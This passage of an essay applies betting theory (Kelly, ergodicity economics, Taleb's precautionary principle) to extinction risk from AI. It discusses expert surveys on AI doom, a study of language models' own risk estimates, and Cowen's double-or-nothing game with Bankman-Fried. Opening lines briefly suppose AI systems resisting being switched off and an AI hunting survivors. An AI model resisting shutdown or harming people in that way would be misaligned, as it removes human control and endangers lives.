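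In effect, they disagree about how long people will be able to call off the bet on AI. People could also lose that option even if AI systems never resist being switched off. Once hospitals and power grids depend on a system, people will die if it is switched off, so its owners will hesitate. Switching it off also can't bring back people it has already killed or stop a pathogen that is already spreading.

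A refuge limits how many people a catastrophe can reach. One of Alexander's readers wrote that humanity now has a single, intertwined civilization, and so only one coin to bet with. Fifty years ago, he wrote, the world's regions were independent enough to serve as backups for one another. He gave this as his reason for working on space settlement.

Humanity already has some of this protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the collapse of civilization would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live all over the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. An AI that wrecked global institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. The paper adds that a population large enough to reproduce has much better prospects than scattered individuals, and that survivors could avoid extinction without rebuilding a civilization.

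A refuge could determine whether someone who applies Kelly's logarithm to the number of people alive should take a gamble. Suppose the gamble will either double the world's population of eight billion or kill everyone outside a refuge of 10,000 people. Winning is one doubling, while losing would cut the population to 1/800,000 of its size, which is nearly 20 halvings. She should accept if her chance of winning is above about 95%. Without the refuge, she should refuse unless she is certain to win.

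But this assumes that the refuge can't fail. If it has any chance of failing, the expected logarithm is minus infinity again and she again refuses everything. No real refuge is perfectly safe, so refuges can change the decision only for someone who treats extinction as a finite loss.

How well a refuge protects people also depends on the threat. A sealed shelter might protect its occupants from a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but it would offer less protection against an AI that was looking for them. A settlement on Mars would not be a separate stake if it died when the supply ships stopped coming.

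Kelly's gambler decides alone how much to bet, but several companies and governments decide how fast AI advances, so one developer's restraint does little if the others carry on. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Information Age reports that more than 1,250 AI researchers signed a 2026 open letter warning that the world does not yet have the technical and political tools to pace progress across the industry.

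### Misjudging the odds

Alexander's gambler knows that she calls the coin correctly 75% of the time. Suppose she is wrong about this and the true figure is 60%. She stakes half her money on each flip when she should stake a fifth, and her wealth typically shrinks by about 3% a round. After 100 rounds, $1,000 typically becomes $33.

The table gives the long-run growth per flip for three stakes, depending on how often she really wins.

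| Stake on each flip | She wins 60% | She wins 75% | She wins 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| 50% | −3.3% | 14.0% | 34.4% |
| 80% | −25.3% | 3.9% | 44.5% |

The 25% stake is never the best of the three by much, but it makes money in every column. Doubt about the odds doesn't always call for a smaller stake. For a given stake, the expected logarithm is linear in the probability of winning, so errors in the two directions cancel. If the gambler thinks 60% and 90% are equally likely to be the true figure, she should act on the average, 75%, and still stake half.

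Doubt is a reason to bet less when errors lean towards optimism, as they probably do for large bets. Among people with honest but imperfect estimates, those who overestimate their chances stake the most. If ten developers each judge whether a system is safe enough to build, and any one of them can go ahead, the most optimistic one decides, and that developer's estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

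A bettor who knows this about herself can correct for it by betting less, which is the reasoning behind fractional Kelly. If she lowers her estimate from 75% to 67.5%, she stakes 35% of her money. If 75% was right, her money grows by 12.5% a round, only slightly less than the 14% from her original stake. If the truth is 60%, she gains 0.8% a round instead of losing 3.3%.

A civilization facing an all-or-nothing gamble can't reduce its stake in this way. It can correct for optimistic risk estimates only by demanding better odds. If people would accept a 2% chance of extinction for some benefit, and know that such estimates tend to be five times too low, they should go ahead only if the estimate is below 0.4%.

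In practice they can't know how far off such estimates tend to be. The gambler can discover her mistake, because 60 wins in 100 flips would be very surprising if her chance of winning each flip were 75%. Insurers and weather forecasters check their probabilities against thousands of outcomes. No such record exists for human extinction. Anyone who looks for past cases belongs to a species that has survived, so they will find none, whether the danger was slight or severe.

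An unbiased record would not be much use here either. We may learn something about asteroids and changes in climate from the extinctions of other species, but no species has yet built a machine more capable than itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that humanity can go extinct after people have judged extinction improbable, or survive after they have judged survival unlikely. If humanity survives the next twenty years, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 30% will both have expected that outcome.

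### How far the experts disagree

Without a record, people ask experts. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean was 18.3%.

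The spread of estimates is more striking than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports estimates of 1% at the 25th percentile and 25% at the 75th, with the highest answers reaching 100%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

These figures have weaknesses beyond the lack of a record. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and they did so in December 2024, before much of the recent progress. AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it sampled. Researchers who are good at building AI systems also aren't necessarily good at forecasting how those systems will affect the world. And the question combines extinction with permanent loss of power, which anyone estimating the size of the stake needs to distinguish.

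Named individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people mean different things by "doom". More recent statements also cover different periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

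Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are probably weak evidence about the risk itself. The models learned from much the same text, which is full of human estimates of this number, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

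People disagree enough about the risk to change decisions. Aaronson, who would accept a risk of up to about 2%, would go ahead if the survey's 25th-percentile estimate were right but refuse if the median were. In the economist Charles Jones's model, even the difference between a 1% and a 2% probability of ruin in a given period matters a great deal.

Someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust, and so weights them equally, should use the mean of 18% rather than the median of 10%, because of the same straight-line relationship that justified averaging the gambler's 60% and 90%. Using the mean makes her conclusion sensitive to a minority with very high estimates. She may reasonably give them less weight, but the betting models don't determine how much less.

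Agreeing about the risk would not make people agree about the stake. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

A further difficulty is that the odds for AI, unlike a coin's, depend on what people do about the risk. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a similar dependence for smaller catastrophes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030 under business as usual,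 but only five with practical precautions.

One of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasters give low risk estimates partly because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, a government that cites those estimates as a reason not to act would remove one of the reasons they were low.

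## Time averages and ensemble averages

People who agree on the odds of a civilizational gamble can still disagree about whether to judge it by its expected value. An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. This hardly matters to a casino, which takes thousands of bets a night and ends the year close to its average, but humanity has only one planet and one history. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, argues that economists rely on averages that describe nobody's experience. *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents his work as a way to reason about consequences without reaching extreme conclusions.

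### Peters's coin

The usual example is a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) repeats it in a version revised in September 2026. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the gambler's expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, whichever comes first. In a long series she gets about as many heads as tails, so she typically loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5.1% a round.

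Two rounds show how both figures can be right. The four equally likely sequences turn $1,000 into $2,250, $900, $900 and $360. The average is $1,102.50, which is two rounds of 5% growth, yet three of the four sequences lose money. The gap between the average and the typical result widens as she plays more rounds.

| Rounds | Mean | Median | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,629 | $590 | 38% |
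| 100 | $131,501 | $5.15 | 14% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 × 10²⁴ | practically nothing | 0.014% |

The 5% is the growth of the ensemble average, which is taken over many parallel copies of the gamble at one moment, while the 5.1% loss is the time average for a single copy followed over a long time.

A few very lucky histories account for the difference. Farmer's *The Peters Paradox* explains that the largest possible gain grows so fast that it outweighs all the likelier losses. After 100 rounds, the gambler needs 56 heads to be ahead and 62 to have at least the mean, and she gets 62 or more about 1% of the time. Histories with 70 heads or more, about 1 in 25,000, supply two-thirds of the mean. Replacing a tail with a head multiplies her wealth by 2.5, but beyond 50 heads, each additional head also makes the total less likely. The two effects balance at 72 heads, which would turn her $1,000 into $2.9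 billion. About one gambler in 250,000 would throw exactly that many.

This arithmetic is not new, and Peters's claim is about why the mean misleads the gambler. Samuelson's investment that returns $2.70 or $0.30 on the dollar behaves in the same way. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler who can choose how much of her wealth to bet on the coin should bet a quarter, which gives growth of 0.6% a round. If she bets more than half, her wealth will shrink in the long run.

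### What "ergodic" means

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014), an early statement of Peters's theory, calls a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its average along a single history converges, with probability one, to that expected value. The score on a die, for example, is ergodic. One person who rolls it ten thousand times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do ten thousand people who roll it once each.

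A gambler's wealth in Peters's coin game fails this test because its expected value keeps rising. But wealth also fails the test in games where expected value is a good guide. Suppose that heads adds $500 and tails takes away $400, however much the gambler has, and that she can go into debt. Her expected wealth rises by $50 every round, so her wealth still isn't ergodic. After 100 rounds the mean and the median are both $6,000, and she is ahead 86% of the time, compared with 14% when the same flips multiply her wealth.

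In this additive game, the change in her wealth each round is ergodic. Its expected value is always $50, and its average over a long history settles at $50. When the flips multiply her wealth, the change in dollars depends on how much she has, so it is no longer ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of her wealth is ergodic. Whether an expected value is useful for a non-ergodic process therefore depends on the quantity being averaged.

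### Ergodicity economics

Peters and his collaborators have built a theory of choice, called ergodicity economics, on this observation. To apply it, one specifies how wealth evolves, looks for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and chooses the gamble that makes this function grow fastest on average. Because the changes are ergodic, their expected value equals the average one person will see over a long time. If bets add to wealth, the function is wealth itself, and she should maximize her expected gain in dollars. If bets multiply wealth, the function is the logarithm of wealth, which gives the Kelly criterion.

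Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, credits Kelly with the rule and calls his own framing of it a "modest contribution". The theory's larger aim is to do without utility functions. Bernoulli explained the logarithm as a matter of psychology, while Peters and Gell-Mann attribute it to the way wealth compounds.

Peters and Adamou extend the recipe beyond these two cases. For wealth that moves continuously, they show that the slope of the function at any level of wealth must be inversely proportional to the size of the random swings there. Swings of constant size give a straight line, and swings proportional to wealth give the logarithm. If the swings grow with the square root of wealth, the function is a square root, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer had proposed as a utility function in 1728. More generally, swings proportional to wealth raised to the power γ give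 the utility function of someone whose relative risk aversion is γ. An economist would say that an investor with γ = 2 dislikes risk more than one with γ = 1, but on Peters and Adamou's reading, she may be acting as someone should when the percentage swings in her wealth grow as she gets richer.

They can even explain why some people seek risk. If swings shrink as wealth grows, a poor person has good reason to gamble, because a fortune is hard to lose once won. They thus offer an explanation of where utility functions come from, which standard theory leaves open. They also predict that the same person's apparent attitude to risk should change if somebody changes how her bets combine.

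### The Copenhagen experiment

David Meder, Oliver Hulme and colleagues in Copenhagen tested that prediction in an experiment published in 2021. Each participant played two versions of a game. In each version, they started with about 1,000 Danish kroner (roughly $150) and made 312 choices between two fifty-fifty gambles. In the additive version, a gamble added money to the player's balance or subtracted money from it. In the multiplicative version, it multiplied the balance by a factor above or below one. At the end of each version, the experimenters drew 10 of the 312 choices at random, played them out and paid the result, limited to between zero and 4,000 kroner.

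Ergodicity economics predicts linear utility in the additive version and log utility in the multiplicative one, so γ should rise from 0 to 1. A person who has a fixed attitude to risk and judges each gamble separately should have the same γ in both. The participants were more averse to risk in the multiplicative version. Peters emphasized this result, citing an early draft, and Peters and Adamou regard it and a later experiment as support for their theory.

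*Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) argues that the draft doesn't show a change in players' utility functions. The experimenters analysed each choice as though the player would receive and keep that gamble's outcome, but players were paid only the final balance. Expected utility theory applies to the final balance, and each gamble's effect on it depends on the others. People could therefore treat single gambles differently without any change in their utility function. The limits on payouts also meant that neither version of the experiment was purely additive or multiplicative.

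Doctor and colleagues also suggest a psychological explanation. Players could not have calculated how their choices would affect the final balance, and the calculation was much harder in the multiplicative version. People tend to avoid gambles whose odds they can't work out, so players may have been more cautious in that version without considering long-run growth.

The direction of the result is weak evidence for Peters's theory, because a rival explanation also predicts it. A better test would be how closely players' γ approached 0 and 1, but the estimates of γ depend on the gamble-by-gamble analysis that the economists dispute.

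Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, look for evidence in choices where the payment is certain but its date isn't. Suppose a person can either receive $100 in two years or flip a coin to decide whether she receives it after one year or three. Averaged over the two outcomes, the flip earns ($100 + $33) / 2, or about $67 a year, compared with $50 for the fixed date. But if she took the flip repeatedly, waiting for each payment before flipping again, she would receive $100 every two years on average, or $50 a year. Standard discounted utility theory predicts that people will prefer the uncertain date, while the time average predicts indifference. In the experiments that Berman and Kirstein reanalyse, people generally didn't prefer the uncertain date, but many avoided it, which the time average doesn't explain either.

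### What the critics say

Peters says that expected utility theory makes an "indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor and colleagues answer that the theory assumes nothing about processes over time. It ranks probability distributions, including those a person faces only once. Nobody has to receive the expected utility, which may not match any possible outcome. The classic justifications by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage involve no averages over people or over time.

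In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of expected utility theory, a person's preferences between gambles have to satisfy a few consistency conditions. For example, if she prefers gamble A to gamble B, she should also prefer a coin flip between A and a third gamble, C, to a coin flip between B and C. If she meets all the conditions, there is some utility function for which she always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. The proof doesn't assume that the gamble is repeated. One can reject the conditions, but Peters's argument about parallel worlds doesn't give a reason to do so.

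In their 2026 revision, Peters and Adamou stand by the criticism, writing that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility" and that such a person is guaranteed to lose utility over time unless her utility function is the one their recipe selects. This is true of someone with linear utility who keeps playing Peters's coin with all her wealth, but not in general. Someone with γ = 2 who can choose her exposure to the same coin would expose about an eighth of her wealth. With probability one, her wealth and utility would both rise over time, and her wealth would grow at 0.47% a round. She would fall behind a Kelly bettor, whose wealth grows at 0.62%, but Samuelson conceded that decades ago and denied that it gave her a reason to change.

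Doctor and colleagues also argue against using growth rates to make choices. Suppose someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds. Under the first, she always loses 99.9% of her wealth in each round and ends with far less than a cent. Under the second, her wealth grows tenfold each round with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise it is multiplied by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which leaves her with practically nothing. She has a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million. Measured in powers of ten, the first process has a growth rate of −3 per round and the second has one of about −19, because the tiny chance of a near-total loss outweighs the likely gains. Anyone who maximizes the growth rate must therefore choose the first process, even though it is certain to leave her with almost nothing.

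This game has three rounds, and the disaster would take 10,000 on average to strike, so it doesn't help a defender of growth rates to reply that it would eventually strike if the rounds went on forever. The example works equally well against someone who has log utility all the way down to zero. Many arguments about existential risk have the same structure, with large likely gains and a small chance of losing practically everything.

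Another complaint is that Peters's ergodicity economics gives everyone the same tolerance for risk. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares its advice with that of expected utility theory for an investor who divides her money between stocks and a safe asset. In ergodicity economics, the share in stocks should equal their expected return above the safe rate, divided by the square of their volatility. Expected utility theory also divides by γ, the investor's risk aversion. If stocks return 7% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset pays 2%, the growth-optimal share is 0.05/0.04, or 125%, so the investor should borrow to buy stocks. With γ = 2 she would hold 62.5% in stocks, and with γ = 4 about 31%. Ergodicity economics has no γ to adjust, so a student and a pensioner who both live off investments get the same advice.

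Peters answers that people may differ less than their circumstances do. Peters and Adamou write that someone with a wage and no savings faces additive changes in wealth, whereas someone with a lot of capital faces multiplicative ones, so the two ought to behave differently even if their personalities are identical. This is surely partly right, but Doctor and colleagues point to thousands of economic studies that find differences between individuals, including one with 2,939 subjects in 30 countries.

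Toda's sharpest question is about people who have both a wage and some savings, as most do. He imagines a person who lives for three periods, earns an uncertain income, and must decide in each period how much to consume and how much to invest in stocks. Toda writes that any first-year doctoral student in economics could set this problem up, and that standard theory yields predictions researchers can check. He doubts that growth-rate maximization has anything to offer here, and calls the programme pseudoscience because it produces so few testable claims. The label seems too strong, because Toda himself derives a testable prediction about portfolios, and Berman and Kirstein derive others about timing.

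The question is a good one, however, and Peters and Adamou's later mathematics supports Toda. If the random swings in someone's wealth are proportional to her wealth, their formula requires the steady part of her wealth's growth to be proportional to it too. A fixed wage breaks this condition because it adds a larger percentage to small savings than to large ones. No function of her wealth then changes in the way the formula requires. If her investments keep growing, the wage will eventually be negligible, which could be a reason to act as a pure investor, but she may retire before then and has living expenses in the meantime.

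In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization "with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues (2023) responded in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* that Ford and Kay wrongly believed ergodicity economics applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They argue that uncertainty is large wherever the model operates. Ford and Kay wrote in a rejoinder that their critics had misread them and had not answered their criticism.

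Peters's coin shows how such a disagreement can arise. With more rounds, the gambler's growth rate becomes more certain but her wealth becomes less certain. The standard deviation of the growth rate falls from about 4.6 percentage points after 100 rounds to 0.46 after 10,000. Yet after 100 rounds, one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides her wealth by about 100, and this factor keeps growing. Hulme and colleagues are therefore right that a great deal of uncertainty remains. But then it is hard to see why the gambler's attitude to that uncertainty shouldn't affect her choice, which is close to what Ford and Kay, and Samuelson before them, had argued.

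Peters's question about averages remains valid despite the dispute over foundations. Peters and Adamou ask whether people actually create an average by pooling and sharing their results, which they sometimes do.

### Separate coins and a shared coin

Suppose the members of a group each flip their own copy of Peters's coin, then pool their money and divide it equally after every round. With two people, both lose 40% in the same round only a quarter of the time, and half the time one person's gain covers the other's loss. The table shows the typical growth rate of their wealth.

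| People sharing, each with her own coin | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 4.9% |

When a large enough group shares its gains and losses, the ensemble average describes each member's outcome. Sharing changes neither the members' attitudes to risk nor the odds on any coin. Peters and Adamou therefore treat insurance and cooperation as ways for people to make their wealth grow faster.

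Collins notes in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that the combined wealth of a large enough population can still grow at 5% a round for a while, even if its members don't share. But this growth depends on the population including the rare winners whose gains keep the mean high. Among ten thousand people, probably nobody will get 70 heads in 100 flips, so their total wealth will probably fall well short of its expected value. Even eight billion separate gamblers would run out of sufficiently lucky members after a couple of hundred rounds.

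Now suppose that the whole group depends on one coin, so everyone gains 50% on heads and loses 40% on tails. Sharing no longer helps, because everyone wins or loses together, and the group's wealth shrinks over time just as a lone gambler's would, however many people belong to it. Each person's odds and the expected total are the same as before, so someone whose utility is linear in the total should not care whether the coins are separate or shared, but someone with log utility in the total should care a great deal.

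The same distinction matters in evolution, as the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have explained. Some animals might leave an average of 1.5 surviving offspring in a good year and 0.6 in a bad one, with good and bad equally likely. If each animal's outcome is independent, perhaps because it depends on meeting a predator, a large population grows by 5% per generation. If the outcome depends on weather that affects all of them together, the population typically shrinks by 5% per generation. A third type that reliably leaves one offspring each would lose out to the first and outlast the second. Natural selection should therefore favour creatures that are more averse to shared risks than to independent ones with the same odds.

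This complicates a claim by Peters and Adamou, who say that growth maximizers have an evolutionary advantage because they accumulate more resources and come to dominate. It holds for shared risks. For separate risks, selection favours the highest average number of offspring, since a thousand animals that carry a gene toss a thousand coins, and the gene's fate depends on the total. (The argument may explain why people fear shared disasters so much. It isn't a reason to think that they are right to, since evolution also favours things nobody would endorse.)

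### Small donors

The difference between separate and shared risk helps to assess an argument associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and intended to give away most of his fortune. A person who spends money on herself benefits less from each extra million dollars. But the problems philanthropists work on are so large that a donor's last million might do nearly as much good as her first, so she should be close to risk-neutral. The argument seems especially strong for a small donor among many.

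Suppose that 10,000 people each give $1,000 to the same charity, and that the good it does rises with the logarithm of its $10 million budget. One donor can first bet her $1,000 at double or nothing. Winning or losing would change the budget by only 0.01%, and the logarithm is nearly linear over that range, so she should accept if her chance of winning is above 50.0025%. A donor who supplied the whole budget and had to bet all of it should refuse unless she was certain to win. The argument is therefore sound for a small donor whose bet is independent of the other donors' bets. She may well end up with nothing to give, but the good done depends on the charity's total budget.

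This argument fails if the donors all bet on the same thing. Suppose all the other donors have staked their entire donations on a single flip of Peters's coin, and the last donor is deciding whether to do the same with her $1,000. If the coin lands heads, she gains $500, but the charity is already 50% richer, so each extra dollar is worth only two-thirds as much to it. If it lands tails, she loses $400 when the charity has already lost 40% of its budget and each dollar is worth five-thirds as much. Her possible gain is therefore worth $333 and her equally likely loss $667, so she should not bet. If the others had staked only a quarter of their donations, which is the Kelly stake for this coin, the gain and loss would each be worth $444 and she would be indifferent. The donors should therefore apply something like the Kelly rule to their combined stake, even though each of them is tiny.

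Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors in his movement, and his fortune depended on cryptocurrency and one company. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many projects lost expected funding at the same time, and customers who had never agreed to such a gamble could not withdraw their deposits. The small-donor argument would not have supported his bets even if all the money had been his.

### Only one Earth

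Extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk. Suppose that each of the world's eight billion people has an independent 1% chance of dying this year from some new technology. Almost exactly 80 million of them will die. If instead there is a 1% chance that the technology kills everybody, the expected number of deaths is still 80 million, and each person's risk is the same. But extinction would leave nobody to recover. After the independent deaths, more than seven billion survivors could look after the bereaved and abandon the technology, and at its present growth rate the population would return to its earlier size in little more than a year.

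The same contrast appears in Alexander's comparison of nuclear power with AI. Accidents at different reactors are mostly separate events, so the world actually experiences the average over many reactors, but there is no such average for a technology that might kill everyone.

There is only one Earth, so there are no others to share their gains with it, and nobody will live through the average of survival and extinction. A reader of Peters might conclude that expected values are therefore meaningless for extinction. That conclusion also requires the premise that an average can guide a choice only if somebody will receive it, which Doctor and colleagues reject.

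The premise has strange consequences in ordinary life. A patient might have to choose between an operation that carries a 1% risk of death and leaves her with a limp, and another that carries a 3% risk and cures her completely. She will have only one operation and can't share her results with other patients, so no ensemble is available to her, yet she would be foolish to ignore the percentages. She has to weigh an additional 2 percentage points of risk of death against a limp, and expected utility is a way to do so consistently. A civilization that must choose between a safer technology and a more useful one is in the same position.

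The time average works no better here, because it requires an endless series of rounds. If the first loss ends the game, that series is as imaginary as the worlds Peters objects to averaging over because nobody can visit them. Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge a related limit. They consider one-shot gambles ill-conceived, since a gamble normally affects what a person can do afterwards, and they write that they did not develop their methods for a player who will drop dead after a single toss. Losing an extinction gamble resembles that case. If one applies their formula anyway, a 1% risk and a 50% risk come out equally bad, as they do under log utility.

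Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post raised similar doubts. One thought the post, like most defences of ergodicity economics, was "just an argument against risk neutral utility". Matthew Ford added that wanting to avoid paradoxes isn't a positive justification for the theory.

Having only one Earth undermines a common defence of linear expected value. An agency that approves hundreds of medicines can reasonably maximize the expected number of lives saved, because its mistakes and successes will roughly average out, and it will save more people in total than it would under almost any other policy. This argument doesn't apply to a gamble with extinction. One can still hold that a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is exactly as bad as the certain loss of 80 million, but this is a claim about the value of lives, and its defenders have to argue for it without appealing to the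 long run.

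## One exposure to ruin and many

Someone who values lives linearly should accept any gamble that raises the expected total, even one that puts everybody at risk. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of producing a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and keep playing, double or nothing.

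One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, so a risk-neutral player accepts. Ten rounds have an expected value of 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 Earths. All of that value comes from the 0.12% chance (0.51¹⁰, about 1 in 840) of winning every round and ending with 1,024 Earths, because a single loss leaves nothing.

Bankman-Fried was willing to take the hypothetical as stated, provided that the new Earth lay in a separate universe. People might eventually have colonized a second Earth in our own universe anyway, in which case copying ours might not double the value. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead him into nonexistence, he answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He never said outright that he would keep playing, though Cowen later described his answer as a yes.

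Six months later, Cowen put the game to the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement, in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022). MacAskill said he would intuitively refuse to stake one galaxy full of bliss on an even chance of filling all 20 billion galaxies within reach. But he found the refusal hard to defend, because expected value seems least trustworthy when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous prize, and 51% is not tiny. He thought someone who refuses would have to say that the future is already close to the upper bound of value. Because he gives weight to several moral views, he would at least want better odds. Cowen offered him 90/10, played 200 times, which leaves about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of survival.

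A short post, *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox*, suggests that advanced civilizations might accept such bets and vanish, which could help explain why we see no sign of them. If a million civilizations each played ten rounds of the 51/49 game, only about 1,190 would survive. But each survivor would have 1,024 worlds, so the total number of inhabited worlds would probably rise. The game could therefore explain why there are few civilizations, but not why there are few inhabited worlds.

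### Taleb and Goetz

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks no gain can justify risking ruin. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, point out that if a small risk of ruin seems reasonable once, it will seem reasonable the next time too. Anyone who keeps accepting such risks will eventually go bust with probability one. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

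The theorem is correct, but it leaves out how long ruin takes. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is 1% after 100 exposures and 63% after 10,000. A civilization that took such a risk once a century would last a million years on average, while one that took a 1 in 10 risk each century would last a thousand. Ruin is eventually certain in both cases, so a rule based only on that certainty would rate the two risks the same.

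Taleb and colleagues also argue that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin. They measure harm as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts. Extinction lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite, and even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. But by the same measure, a benefit that lasts for ever, such as the eradication of a disease, is infinite too. The theorem about repeated risks also undermines the claim that this harm is infinite. If a civilization would face a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year whatever it decided, it could expect to last another 10,000 years, and losing those years to ruin today would be a large but finite loss.

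They would probably reply that the hazard from nature is practically zero, since life has survived more than three billion years of natural variation. But that record includes mass extinctions, which a civilization might not have survived. Ignoring some risks as practically zero also requires a threshold, and setting one means deciding how much risk is worth accepting to live an ordinary life, which is a cost-benefit judgement.

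Their distinction between local and systemic harm is more useful. They would allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident stays local, but not for genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably and damage ecosystems everywhere. Even someone who doubts their claims about crops can agree that evidence of a systemic danger may come too late to be useful. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives a more modest reason for distrusting cost-benefit analysis. It argues that the method fails where statistical averages are unreliable, which can happen even when the possible harm is finite.

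Phil Goetz accepted similar arithmetic and drew the opposite conclusion about what is rational. His example was the first atomic test, before which, by one account, some of the bomb's makers put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Losing the war seemed far more likely than that, and for the people involved it could be as bad as dying, so Goetz thought they were right to go ahead. But if somebody takes an equally good gamble once a century, life lasts only about 33 million years on average. If the pace of events doubles every century, he put the figure at about 2,000 years. Better reasoning wouldn't help, in his view, because each decision really is in the interest of the people who make it. (A reader replied that the scientists should have allowed at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in their calculation. At that rate life would last about 100,000 years.)

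Goetz claimed more generally that someone who maximizes expected utility must accept nearly a 1% risk of destroying everything in exchange for a 1% increase in utility. The threshold is 0.99%, since 1.01 × 0.9901 = 1. Accepting a 0.9% risk for each such increase is like playing Cowen's game in small steps. After 1,000 steps, expected utility is about 2.5 times its starting value, and the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 8,400.

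He noticed a difficulty himself. In an imaginary infinite deck, half the cards double your utility for the rest of your life, a tenth kill you, and the others do nothing. Each draw multiplies expected utility by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.4, so by that measure it is always worth drawing another card, but a person who always does so is certain to die. The difficulty arises because there is no limit on the number of draws. If the rules allow only 100, the player can maximize expected utility by taking them all. Without a limit, any plan to stop is worse than a plan to stop one card later, and never stopping is the worst plan.

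### When the same bet comes round again

A fixed number of rounds can be described as a single gamble. Ten rounds of Cowen's game give a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of nothing. Someone who cares only about final outcomes should give the same answer whether Cowen offers this gamble all at once or over ten rounds, so people's horror at repeated play must be a reaction to the odds and the prize.

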